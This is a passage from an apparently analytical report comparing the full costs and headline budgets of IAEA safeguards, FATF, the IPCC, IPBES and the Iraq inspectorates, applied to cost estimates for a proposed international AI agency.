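| Regular budget | 442.1 | 2.6 |
| Safeguards, including money it hopes to raise | 223.7 | 1.3 |
| Safeguards, with a share of central administration | 205–220 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Safeguards, regular budget only | 172.4 | 1.0 |

Citing €442.1 million as the price of nuclear inspection overstates it by a factor of about two and a half. The safeguards budget is 11 times FATF's budget, but using the €442.1 million figure makes it appear 29 times as large.

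The €172.4 million is somewhat too low for a stand-alone inspectorate. It includes €13.5 million for shared services but none of the €94.6 million for central administration, which pays for lawyers, accountants, recruiters and building security. Safeguards' share of that €94.6 million would be half if it were divided in proportion to the programmes' regular budgets, or about a third if it were divided in proportion to all their resources. A little over €200 million is therefore a better starting point for planning.

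Much of the work takes place away from nuclear sites. The three divisions that carry out safeguards in particular groups of states receive €68.6 million. Instruments cost €25.0 million, computing €18.2 million, information analysis €14.4 million and laboratory work €12.6 million. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to a statement by the head of the safeguards department quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. The agency spent €161.8 million of its regular budget on verification that year, or about €11,600 per day in the field. A body that budgeted only for inspectors' pay and travel would have little money left to analyse what they collected.

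In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It spent €164.4 million on verification, according to *The Agency’s Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). That is an average of at most €55,000 per activity, or €139,000 if all of the agency's regular operating spending, €418.1 million, is counted.

Exchange rates slightly complicate the budget figures. The IAEA prepares its budget as if one euro were worth one dollar, but it bills members partly in dollars. The safeguards component for 2026 consists of €146.0 million and $26.5 million. At $1.10 to the euro, it is worth €170.0 million.

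### Donations and postponed bills

The budget document marks some planned work as "unfunded", meaning that the regular budget does not cover it and the agency will look for donors. For verification in 2026, the unfunded work comes to €40.2 million of operations and €11.1 million of investment.

The agency is counting on donors to pay for some basic needs. It plans to invest €12.1 million in safeguards equipment and systems in 2026, but only €1.0 million of that is in the regular budget. Training for national authorities has €1.0 million in the regular budget and needs another €3.6 million. The regular budget provides nothing for one group of nuclear-weapon states that have volunteered facilities for inspection, and the agency is seeking €845,000 for them.

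The agency is seeking €187.6 million in extrabudgetary contributions for 2026, excluding aid projects, but it may not receive the full amount. In 2024 its extrabudgetary programme fund spent €141.2 million, about three quarters as much.

Some of the agency's programmes depend on donors far more than others. Nuclear security, which protects material from theft and sabotage, has €7.3 million in the regular budget for 2026 and needs another €43.0 million. Its full programme is nearly seven times its regular budget, compared with 1.3 times for verification. The EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee in May that nuclear security was still "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding".

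The cash freeze on the regular budget removes €51.0 million from the agency's proposed budget over 2026 and 2027 by leaving out a planned 3.8 per cent annual price adjustment. About €6.5 million of that comes from verification in 2026. The G-77 noted in May that the draft update for 2027 would keep the freeze. In the budget document, the agency encourages members to offer co-funding or in-kind contributions for safeguards, which would raise the ratio of full cost to headline budget.

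Other costs will fall on later budgets. The IAEA pays for retired officials' health insurance as the bills arrive and has set nothing aside for future bills. This liability stood at €409 million at the end of 2023. Its safeguards department has about 55,600 pieces of equipment and other assets, which cost more than €259 million in total. From the late 2020s, it expects replacing them to require more money than it has received in the past, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

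In the agency's accounts, the 2024 expenses of the regular budget and working capital funds were €475.8 million, 14 per cent more than the €418.1 million of spending measured against the budget. The higher figure includes wear on equipment and benefits that staff have earned but not yet received. The safeguards ratio below leaves these costs out because the estimates for network bodies also mostly start from budgets or cash spending.

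An approved budget is a better guide to spending at the IAEA than at the IPCC. The IAEA used 98.2 per cent of its operational regular budget in 2024, while the IPCC used about two thirds of its budget in 2025. But IAEA members do not always pay on time. In June 2026 the Director General warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid, according to an EU statement (2026).

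A budget line can also outlast the plan behind it. The 2026 budget, printed in July 2025, includes €12.8 million for verification in Iran. In June 2026, while negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme continued, the IAEA Director General told the agency's board that he was ready to support "an eventual agreement" through verification (IAEA, 2026).

### What states and operators supply

*Support programmes.* In the year to June 2025, 23 states and the European Commission supported safeguards through 281 tasks, according to the IAEA safeguards report. The United States supplied a system that measures uranium in cylinders at enrichment plants. Germany's programme delivered software for a handheld radiation detector, and Sweden and Finland helped test a robot that checks spent fuel under water.

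The report counts these tasks but does not price them. If each was worth between €50,000 and €200,000 a year, the total would be €14 million to €56 million. At IPBES's rate, €50,000 would pay for about a third of a P-4 officer, and €200,000 for slightly more than one. Some support arrives as cash and may already appear among the extrabudgetary contributions.

Governments also provide sites for training. Of 78 safeguards courses for staff that year, 34 took place outside Vienna, mainly at members' nuclear facilities. New inspectors need to practise around real reactors and fuel stores, which the IAEA could not easily rent.

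Governments can also pay for specialists, known as cost-free experts, to work inside the IAEA. The General Assembly's decision to phase out gratis personnel applied to the UN's own secretariat, but the IAEA is autonomous and can still accept them. At IPBES's P-4 rate, one expert costs about €164,000 a year, so ten would add 1 per cent to the safeguards budget.

*National laboratories.* Inspectors collect samples of nuclear material to check a state's accounts, and environmental samples that may reveal undeclared activity. The agency has its own laboratories near Vienna, but it also relies on a network of 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission. The safeguards report gives no value for their work. The €12.6 million budgeted for analysis may pay for some of it, so an estimate should cover only what the laboratories do without charge.

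Most states with safeguards agreements must run a national accounting system to track their nuclear material and report it to the IAEA, which checks the reports. The agency acknowledges that its effectiveness depends "to a large extent" on these systems. If a state closed its accounting office, inspectors would have no declared figures to verify.

Only part of the cost is due to the IAEA's requirements, however. A company that owns enriched uranium has to track it anyway for safety, security and financial reasons. The added cost comes from preparing reports in the agency's format, answering its questions and accompanying its inspectors. This added cost is small for the 99 states with a simplified arrangement for countries that have little or no nuclear material.

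Inspectorate budgets leave out the time that operators spend on inspections. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the state and the IAEA each bear their own costs. The IAEA repays a state or operator only for extraordinary expenses that result from its own request and that it agreed in advance to cover. It reports how long its inspectors spend in the field but not how many hours operators spend with them.

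An operator's largest cost may be lost output rather than staff time. A fuel factory, for example, may have to stop production while it measures its stock. Part of that stoppage would happen anyway, since factories also take stock for their own purposes. Without plant records, there is no sound way to separate that part from the rest, so the ratio below leaves out lost output.

*National intelligence.* In November 2011 the IAEA reported on possible military work in Iran's nuclear programme, using its own information and information from more than ten member states. Governments do not publish what such information costs them. They would collect most of it without the IAEA, so under the boundary used for network bodies, only the cost of selecting it and briefing the agency counts. Replacement cost is hardly meaningful, because the agency could buy satellite images but not a government's network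 of informants.

### Euratom's inspections in the EU

The European Commission runs the inspectorate of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) from Luxembourg. Its inspectors check that operators throughout the EU use civil nuclear material as they have declared. They cover all civil material in France, whereas the IAEA inspects only facilities that France, as a nuclear-weapon state, has made available.

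The two inspectorates often visit sites together and share cameras, seals and measurements, but each reaches its own conclusions. They jointly developed software for reviewing data from monitoring equipment, which the IAEA authorised for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025. In Finland they are preparing to monitor a plant that will seal spent fuel in containers for burial.

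Most of Euratom's budget should not be added to the IAEA's as an incremental cost, even if the agency would need more inspectors and equipment in Europe without Euratom. Euratom enforces its own treaty, which dates from 1957, and the EU would still want its inspections if the IAEA closed. The Commission's direct help to the IAEA should be counted, but it already is, as one of the support programmes.

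Planners measuring how much checking Europe's nuclear material receives should count both the Euratom and IAEA inspectorates. If Euratom's cost €50 million a year, enough for 200 people at €180,000 each and €14 million for travel and equipment, adding it would raise the IAEA's safeguards ratio by 0.3. But that total would include checks that the IAEA does not require, especially in France.

The United Kingdom gives some idea of what happens without Euratom. When it left Euratom's safeguards system at the end of 2020, its national nuclear regulator took over the inspections and their staffing costs, so the IAEA did not have to cover them from its headline budget.

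### A full-to-headline ratio for safeguards

The next table applies the cost layers used for network bodies to the IAEA's safeguards. Donated expert time has no separate row because experts mostly help the agency through support programmes. The costs per person and the workloads are assumptions. The number of states excludes those with the simplified arrangement, and the counts of sites and inspector days are rounded.

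| Layer | Main assumptions | Low, € million | High, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards budget | Regular budget for 2026 | 172.4 | 172.4 |
| Extrabudgetary money | Donors give 50–100% of the €51.3 million sought | 25.6 | 51.3 |
| Premises | 39% of the agency's €10.2 million of in-kind contributions in 2024 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Support programmes and cost-free experts | 281 tasks at €50,000–€200,000 | 14.1 | 56.2 |
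| Outside laboratories | 26 laboratories, 1–4 unpaid person-years each at €150,000 | 3.9 | 15.6 |
| National authorities | 92 states, 2–10 person-years each at €100,000 | 18.4 | 92.0 |
| Operators' records and reports | 1,300 sites, 0.1–0.5 person-years each at €100,000 | 13.0 | 65.0 |
| Operators' time during visits | 14,000 inspector days, 1–3 staff days each, at €100,000 a year | 6.4 | 19.1 |
| Total | | 257.8 | 475.6 |

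The agency's in-kind contributions, worth €10.2 million in 2024, consist mainly of premises in Austria and Monaco. Austria's provision of the Vienna headquarters accounted for €7.5 million of that total.

| What the total includes | Ratio to the safeguards budget |
|---|---|
| Budget, extrabudgetary money and in-kind support | 1.3–1.7 |
| The same, plus national authorities | 1.4–2.3 |
| The same, plus operators | 1.5–2.8 |

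FATF's ratio of 1.2 to 2.5 includes the work of officials in assessed countries but excludes the time of private firms. The comparable ratio for the IAEA, which includes national authorities but excludes operators, is 1.4 to 2.3, within FATF's range. The budget of an inspectorate that employs its own inspectors can therefore leave out as large a share of the full cost as the budget of a body that borrows its assessors.

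Without the inspected side's work, the IAEA's ratio is 1.3 to 1.7 and FATF's is about 1.0 to 1.2. Much of this difference arises because FATF's headline budget includes voluntary contributions, while the IAEA's safeguards budget does not. Adding the IAEA's extrabudgetary contributions to its headline budget lowers its ratio to between 1.1 and 1.3.

Including a share of central administration in the headline figure makes less difference. Using the higher estimate of €220 million lowers the full ratio from 1.5–2.8 to 1.4–2.4.

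National authorities and operators together add between €38 million and €176 million, the most uncertain part of the estimate. The estimate gives every authority the same range, although one that oversees reprocessing plants must do far more work than one with a single research reactor. Time records from about a dozen authorities and operators, in both large and small programmes, would narrow the range.

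### From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC

The two UN inspectorates for Iraq had similar tasks but different staffing. The Security Council created the first, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), under Resolution 687 in April 1991, after the Gulf War. It had to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

UNSCOM was an inspectorate, but it was staffed like a network body. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries. The United States also lent a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, and Germany and later Chile provided helicopters.

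Resolution 699 made Iraq liable for UNSCOM's full costs. In the early years the money came largely from frozen Iraqi assets and donor governments. From December 1996, the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under UN control, set aside 0.8 per cent of the proceeds for weapons inspection. Sales were at first limited to $2 billion every six months, so the share for inspection could reach about $32 million a year. The oil money did not pay most of the UNSCOM inspectors' salaries.

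UNSCOM had roughly 100 people in Iraq at a time in its later years. If governments paid all of them, at an assumed $100,000 to $180,600 each, their work was worth $10 million to $18 million a year. Adding that to the $32 million gives a total 1.3 to 1.6 times as large. The true ratio was probably higher, since this estimate leaves out the lent aircraft, the intelligence and any seconded officials in New York.

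Borrowing staff from governments gave UNSCOM quick access to people who had worked on missiles or biological weapons, most of whom were in national laboratories and armed forces. It also left UNSCOM open to the charge that it served those governments. In late 1997 Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors, accusing them of spying. The remaining inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and UNSCOM never returned. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, denied that he had let any country use UNSCOM for its own ends.

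In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 required its staff to be international civil servants, independent of their governments. UNMOVIC paid them from its share of Iraq's oil revenue. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but did not offer them UNMOVIC's findings in return.

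Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that UNMOVIC had 260 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, including about 100 inspectors and 60 people who ran its aircraft. He said, "All serve the United Nations and report to no one else." He later put the cost of inspections at about $80 million a year, two and a half times UNSCOM's initial share of oil revenue.

Moving salaries onto the budget explains only part of that increase. Paying 100 inspectors at IPBES's P-4 rate would cost $18 million, less than two fifths of the $48 million difference. UNMOVIC also had to pay for air operations that governments had largely provided to UNSCOM, and build up its operation in Iraq within a few months. Prices had also risen. The comparison is rough because the UNSCOM figure is an allocation for a quieter period, while Blix's figure is for inspections at full strength.

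Critics of the new arrangement, including some former UNSCOM inspectors, objected that UN recruitment rules would deprive UNMOVIC of expertise. A weapons designer might agree to be lent for a few months but not to leave a national laboratory for a UN contract. UNMOVIC dealt with this partly by training a reserve. Blix expected to have about 350 qualified experts on its roster by early 2003, many more than were in Iraq at any one time.

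UNMOVIC received 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil sales under the UN oil-for-food programme. Those sales exceeded $15 billion in 2000, so its share that year was more than $120 million. This income let UNMOVIC recruit and train staff for nearly three years before Iraq admitted its inspectors in November 2002, without asking governments for donations. Few other inspectorates could rely on such a source, because it required the Security Council to control the inspected country's main export.

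UNMOVIC still needed help that its budget did not cover. Employers had to release the experts on its roster when it called them. For reconnaissance in February and March 2003, it also used a U-2 supplied by the United States and Mirage aircraft supplied by France.

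## When comparing the two kinds of budget misleads

The IAEA's regular budget is nearly 29 times FATF's, which makes it look far cheaper to borrow assessors than to employ inspectors. People who distrust that impression usually reason like this:

1. A network body's budget omits much of the work behind its reports.
2. An inspectorate's budget omits less.
3. The two kinds of body do comparable jobs.
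4. Comparing headline budgets therefore makes network bodies look cheaper than they are.

IPBES and the IPCC fit the claim about network bodies well, since each uses resources worth at least twice its cash spending. FATF fits it less well, since most of the work missing from its budget is the time officials spend preparing their own country's evaluation. There is good reason to leave this time out of FATF's accounts, just as a tax office's accounts leave out the hours people spend on their tax returns. But a government would count those hours in the whole cost of collecting tax, and the officials' time is likewise part of the whole cost of FATF's evaluations.

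The claim that inspectorates' budgets omit less of the full cost is harder to defend. The full cost of IAEA safeguards is 1.4 to 2.3 times the safeguards budget when national authorities are included but operators are left out, which is within FATF's range. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that a nuclear facility must count and measure all its material, then submit a list with the type, quantity, form and location of each item. The inspectors then check this work, but the inspectorate does not pay for it.

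The IAEA pays its own inspectors, whereas FATF does not pay its assessors. This difference matters to anyone working out how many people a new agency must hire, but it is little help in estimating how much work each budget leaves out.

The weakest claim is that the two kinds of body do comparable jobs. The IPCC does no inspections, and FATF resembles the IAEA only in part. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the IAEA can inspect a state and report what it finds, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions or take military action. FATF also examines countries, reports on them and leaves governments to act. But a FATF team visits a country for about three weeks in a six-year round, while the IAEA carries out some 3,000 field activities a year and leaves cameras running between visits.

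Countries sometimes inspect each other without an international inspectorate. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. If their number stayed constant, they spent 390 person-years at one site, none of which appeared in an international agency's budget. That is more than the 332 person-years estimated for IPCC authors' work on the Seventh Assessment.

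### Four bodies on one basis

The estimates so far use different rates for a year of a person's time, from $52,000 for an IPBES expert to €150,000 for laboratory staff. The next table prices every year of donated or national work at €100,000, so that differences between the bodies come from the amount of work. It uses exchange rates of $1.10 and CHF 0.935 to the euro.

The IPCC's low figure is based on three months' work from each of its 664 authors and editors. The high figure is based on six months each and adds contributing authors, chapter scientists and reviewers. Both figures spread the work over the budget years 2025 to 2028. FATF's range for lent staff depends on whether it repays their employers, and assumes the number of lent staff hasn't changed since 2023–24. The headline figure for safeguards includes a share of the IAEA's central administration, because the other bodies mostly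 pay for their own management. Every row excludes government delegations, private firms and the cost of complying with rules.

| Body and period | Headline, € million a year | Other cash, lent staff and services | Donated or national work | Full cost | Full-to-headline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPBES, average of 2019–20 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 5.2–10.3 | 10.4–15.6 | 2.8–4.2 |
| IPCC, average of 2025–28 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.2–14.5 | 16.7–27.1 | 2.2–3.5 |
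| FATF, 2025 | 15.4 | 0–1.9 | 4.1–13.9 | 19.5–31.2 | 1.3–2.0 |
| IAEA safeguards, 2026 | 205–220 | 46–122 | 18–92 | 270–434 | 1.3–2.0 |

The headline figures for IPBES and the IPCC are for cash spending. The IPCC figure assumes that the organization keeps spending about two thirds of its budget. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

FATF and IAEA safeguards have the same ratio of full cost to headline budget, so correcting both budgets does not reliably make FATF look more expensive relative to the IAEA. The headline budget for safeguards is 13 to 14 times FATF's, and the full cost is 9 to 22 times FATF's, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the headline one. This is a problem for the argument because FATF is the network body whose work is most like an inspector's.

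The argument is stronger for the scientific bodies. The headline budget for safeguards is 26 to 28 times the IPCC's, but the full cost is only 10 to 26 times as high. Compared with IPBES, the headline budget is 55 to 59 times as high and the full cost 17 to 42 times. Headline budgets do make these two bodies look too cheap, although few people would expect a review of published research to cost as much as worldwide inspections.

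### How high the ratio would have to be

A network body's full cost equals an inspectorate's when its full-to-headline ratio reaches a break-even value:

*R\* = F / H*

*F* is the inspectorate's full cost and *H* is the network body's headline budget. For FATF to match IAEA safeguards, the low value of *F*/*H* is 270 divided by 15.4, or about 18.

| Network body | Ratio needed to match IAEA safeguards | Estimated ratio |
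|---|---|---|
| IPBES | 72–116 | 2.8–4.2 |
| IPCC | 35–56 | 2.2–3.5 |
| FATF | 18–28 | 1.3–2.0 |

None of the three comes close to even the low value. To reach it, FATF's members would have to supply about 2,500 person-years of work annually, or more than 400 for each of six evaluations. The highest estimate for one evaluation is 26 person-years, including the secretariat's share. Time records might show that the estimates are wrong by half or even by a factor of three, but the gap would still be large.

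Changing which costs are counted could close this gap, however. Australia planned to spend about $27 million a year on reforming its money-laundering rules. If all 37 active FATF members spent that much and it counted as a cost of FATF, FATF's ratio would be about 60. The IAEA's ratio would then have to include what states and companies spend on complying with nuclear rules, which could be just as large.

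The break-even ratio is much lower when two bodies do the same job. When the IMF leads an assessment that FATF could have led, the cost in the IMF's budget is 1.7 to 1.9 times what it would have been in FATF's, because the IMF pays the assessors. This range is a better guide to how far accounting alone can distort a comparison. The rest of the gap between FATF and the IAEA comes mostly from what they do and how often they do it.

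### Cash, total spending and authority

Which figure to use depends on why someone is comparing the bodies. The table shows three common questions, with the IAEA's safeguards as the example.

| Question | Measure that fits | IAEA safeguards, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must members pay in cash? | The contributions they have agreed to pay | €205–220 million, with a share of administration |
| What does society spend in total? | Full cost, including the inspected side | €289–518 million, with operators' time |
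| What can the body do on its own authority? | Unconditional cash in hand, together with legal powers | At most the agreed contributions, and less when members pay late |

The headline budget is the right measure for a finance ministry that has to pay a share of it. States fund the IAEA through both compulsory and voluntary contributions (Mayhew and Kirsten, *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, 2023), so a ministry that also expects to donate should add the planned donation to its share.

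The headline budget shows what members agreed to pay, which may be less than the work costs. The IAEA found €4.4 million of efficiency savings for 2026 and 2027, far less than the €51.0 million the budget freeze removed. If prices rise by 3.8 per cent a year, as the agency expected, the safeguards work that cost €172 million before the freeze will cost about €186 million in 2027.

The full cost is the better measure of society's total, preferably with people's time priced at what they would otherwise have produced. This total is also the most uncertain of the three. The range for safeguards is €229 million wide, which is more than the entire headline figure for safeguards.

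An approved budget is a poor guide to what a body can do without anyone's permission, because the money may arrive late or with conditions. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the IAEA's annual budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. Forty-five per cent of the 2026 regular budget is €199 million, more than the budget assigns directly to safeguards. In June 2026 the agency had enough cash to last until mid-August.

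The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions. Its trust fund held CHF 14.7 million on 1 January 2026, down from CHF 17.8 million a year earlier, according to the IPCC fundraising paper. At the 2025 rate of spending, that would last about two years without new contributions. By this measure, the IPCC was less exposed to a missed payment than an agency whose members are obliged to pay.

An international body's authority depends only partly on its money. The IPCC cannot make a university release an ecologist, however much money it has. The IAEA has a legal right to enter declared nuclear sites, and FATF can require its members to supply assessors. FATF's budget does not show this power, although FATF would need a larger budget without it.

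### In defence of the headline budget

Some people argue for leaving national work out of an international body's costs altogether, because governments would do most of it anyway and including it would overstate those costs.

The estimates above already leave out as much of that work as possible. Most of what remains would not happen without the international bodies. A prosecutor would not spend weeks assessing another country's courts, and an oceanographer would not answer thousands of comments on an IPCC chapter. The employer pays the prosecutor's salary either way, so its extra cash cost may be close to zero, but the prosecutor's cases at home have to wait.

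The other defence is that a body with its own money is more independent, because it can spend that money as it chooses, whereas a lender can recall a seconded official. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, gives the example of the World Health Organization, which gets more than 75 per cent of its budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus pandemic a global health emergency because it feared losing China's money. Curl concludes that an AI organisation should be able to perform its core functions even if it lost all its voluntary contributions.

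If governments and universities withdrew everyone they lend or release, the IPCC could not write a report. FATF would lose its assessors, though its rules make assessors harder to withdraw. The IAEA would keep its inspectors but lose some of their equipment, training and laboratory support.

This is a good argument for looking at the headline budget, but anyone worried about independence also needs to look at the resources outside it, which show how much a body depends on others. The IPCC's budget does not show that the unit supporting Working Group III drew nine of its ten staff from the United States. Curl also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas to cap any single donor's share of a programme's budget. A similar cap of 30 per cent on staff would have limited the United States to three of those ten posts.

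The same concern applies to the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which started work while the UN was cutting its regular budget. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* treats predictable resources and safeguards against conflicts of interest as preconditions for trust in the panel. A modest budget could make the secretariat secure, but it would not protect the panel if members' employers stopped giving them time for the work.

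### Cost per evaluation and per day in the field

Dividing cost by output seems a fairer way to compare bodies of different sizes. The next table does this for FATF and IAEA safeguards. It assumes six FATF evaluations a year, each with eight or nine people on site for 13 to 16 days, and 3,000 IAEA field activities that take 14,000 inspector days. The activity count is rounded from the 2024 figure and the day count from the 2023 figure.

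| Measure | FATF | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Headline cost per evaluation or field activity | €2.6 million | €68,000–73,000 |
| Full cost per evaluation or field activity | €3.3–5.2 million | €90,000–145,000 |
| Headline cost per person-day in the field | €18,000–25,000 | €15,000–16,000 |
| Full cost per person-day in the field | €23,000–50,000 | €19,000–31,000 |

A FATF evaluation appears to cost about 36 times as much as an IAEA field activity. The two bodies look similar in cost per day, with FATF if anything more expensive. Someone could quote the first row to argue that networks are wasteful, or the last row to argue that both models cost about the same.

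Comparing the two budgets shows little about efficiency. A FATF evaluation covers a whole country's laws, courts, police and banks, while a field activity may involve a single facility. FATF's budget also pays for writing standards and following up old evaluations. If a person-year costs €100,000, the staff time for one evaluation costs only €0.8 million to €2.6 million, including the assessed country's staff.

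Cost per field day is a particularly poor measure for a body that is trying to reduce its field days. Andersson Sundén and her co-authors found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. If cameras let the IAEA cut its field days by a tenth while coverage and total cost stayed the same, its cost per field day would rise by 11 per cent.

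A day of inspection can cost little and still miss what matters. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that before 1991 the IAEA was inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while a secret weapons programme operated in adjacent buildings. The agency's cost per day would not have revealed this failure. The inspection system focused on declared sites, and states afterwards pushed the agency to look for undeclared ones as well.

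Unit costs are more useful for comparing one body over time, or two bodies that do the same task by the same procedure, as the FATF and IMF do in their assessments. Comparing the actual staff time they spend on those assessments would be more informative than any of the figures in the table.

### Budgets in proposals for an AI agency

Curl's article is the fullest attempt to estimate the cost of an international AI organisation from the budgets of existing organisations. It reviews 20 organisations, sorts them by function and gives a budget range for each function. The two most relevant annual ranges here are $5 million to $50 million for building scientific consensus and $50 million to $500 million for enforcing standards.

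For the scientific body, Curl cites the IPCC's annual budget of $10 million. On the boundary used above, the IPCC's full cost is $18 million to $30 million a year, still within Curl's range. But Curl doubts that volunteers would be enough, because reports on AI would need updating far more often than the IPCC's, which come out every five to seven years. If an AI body needed as much work per year as the IPCC and paid its experts $500,000 per person-year, it would cost $35 million to $86 million a year, including the secretariat and support units. That could exceed the top of Curl's range even before allowing for more frequent reports.

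The choice of $500,000 matters a great deal. Andersson Sundén and her co-authors put the pay of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). If an AI inspectorate had about 100 inspectors, as the OPCW does, it would spend $8 million to $13 million a year on their pay at existing rates and $50 million to $300 million at industry rates. It would not need to match industry pay for everyone, since checking serial numbers on chips doesn't require the ability to train a frontier model. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, so a body that copied the rule would have to replace about 14 of its 100 inspectors every year.

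Curl calls the IAEA the most cited example of enforcing standards. The full cost of IAEA safeguards at their present scale is about $300 million to $480 million, or $320 million to $570 million with operators' time. A planner who wants an agency of that scale should therefore use the upper part of Curl's range, or slightly more. The lower part would suit a much smaller job, such as inspecting a few dozen sites.

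Curl also suggests that an AI agency could charge companies for audits. About 45 companies paying $200,000 each would bring in $9 million a year, which Curl rounds to $10 million. This would cover 2 or 3 per cent of the full cost of a safeguards-sized system. The fees would lower what governments pay, but the audits would take just as much work.

Baker compares a possible system for verifying AI chips with the IAEA by the number of inspections, the number of items checked and the production lost, rather than by money. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, so Baker expects the number of inspections to be manageable. At the IAEA's cost per field activity, one visit a year to 1,000 data centres would cost €68 million to €73 million on the headline measure, or €90 million to €145 million at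 full cost. These amounts assume that inspecting a data centre takes as much work as inspecting an average nuclear site, which nobody has tested at scale.

A proposal has to specify whether it counts lost production, because that loss could be far larger than the agency's own cost. Baker assumes that inspections stop the average nuclear facility for two days a year and estimates the loss at 0.002 per cent of world output. If world output is $100 trillion, that is $2 billion, about four times the highest full-cost estimate for safeguards in the table of four bodies. Part of that loss would occur without inspections. For AI chips, Baker estimates 0.006 per cent, or $6 billion, after deliberately assuming that AI chips produce all of world output. Baker warns that all these calculations are extremely rough.

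Several proposals would leave much of the work with national bodies. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international agency that builds on the existing network of AI institutes. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common safety tests and help governments build regulatory capacity. They give no budget for it. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposes giving that network a secretariat with a small permanent staff. Under Belfield's (2025) plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, national regulators would assess risky training runs and audit data centres, and an international agency would check that their systems met a common standard.

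Agencies of this kind could have very small headline budgets. Suppose a secretariat employs ten people at IPBES's P-4 rate, for $1.8 million a year, and members run twenty joint tests on the scale of the 2025 language exercise. At $150,000 per person-year, the tests would use national staff time worth $3.9 million to $10.8 million. The full-to-headline ratio would be 3.2 to 7.0, higher than for any of the four bodies in the table. The ratio would be lower if it left out staff time spent on tests the institutes wanted to run anyway.

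That ratio should not include the institutes' entire budgets. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has an operating budget of $15 million and would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, according to IFP, a US think tank. If Congress provided the extra $69 million, the network's full cost would rise only by the value of any extra hours spent on joint work.

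The inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and her co-authors propose would have a similar gap in its budget, even though it would employ its own inspectors. It would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing continuously, and send inspectors mainly when something looked wrong. Grid operators, customs agencies and cloud companies would supply much of the data. They already collect some of it, so the extra cost would come from making it consistent and sending it to the inspectorate. Krawec describes another task for companies, which is to prepare a detailed inventory of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists that nuclear facilities prepare.

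Curl's ranges for joint research and for sharing the benefits of AI, $1 billion to $10 billion each, apply to a different kind of organisation. Curl points out that technology companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which a public research body could hardly match. Computing power would be one of such a body's main costs, so the IPCC and the IAEA are not much help in estimating its budget.

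### What a body should disclose

Most of the uncertainty in these comparisons comes from missing records. A body could remove much of it by publishing four facts about each kind of outside support. The table gives these facts for the officer UNEP lends to IPBES, though the exclusions and the number of working days are assumptions.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Person-days | 220 a year |
| Who paid | UNEP, with no repayment from IPBES |
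| Valuation rate | $180,600 a year, the standard cost of a P-4 post in 2019–20 |
| Exclusions | Office space, recruitment and UNEP's management time |

Person-days are the most important figure to publish, because readers can apply their own prices to them. IPBES uses a salary of $52,000, but readers can redo the calculation with another salary because it also publishes the headcount and the assumed share of time. They couldn't do this with only a dollar total. Bodies should also say whether their person-days come from time records or from a guess.

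Naming the payer helps prevent double counting if the entry also shows whether the money is already in the body's own budget. The exclusions should cover at least government delegations, the party being inspected or assessed, compliance costs and lost production, because including any of them can change the result more than a more accurate salary figure would.

Inspectorates should publish the same facts. The IAEA could ask operators after each visit how many staff days it took. Some operators may not want to reveal how many people work at a sensitive site, but publishing a total for each type of facility would be enough. Lenders of staff may also be tempted to overstate their contributions, so the body should check a sample of the entries.

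Keeping such records need not take long. If each of the IPCC's 664 authors and editors spent ten minutes every quarter estimating their hours, the total would be about 440 hours a year, or a quarter of one person's working time. If the IPCC's list of in-kind contributions also had columns for days worked and the rate used to value them, it would supply most of the missing information.
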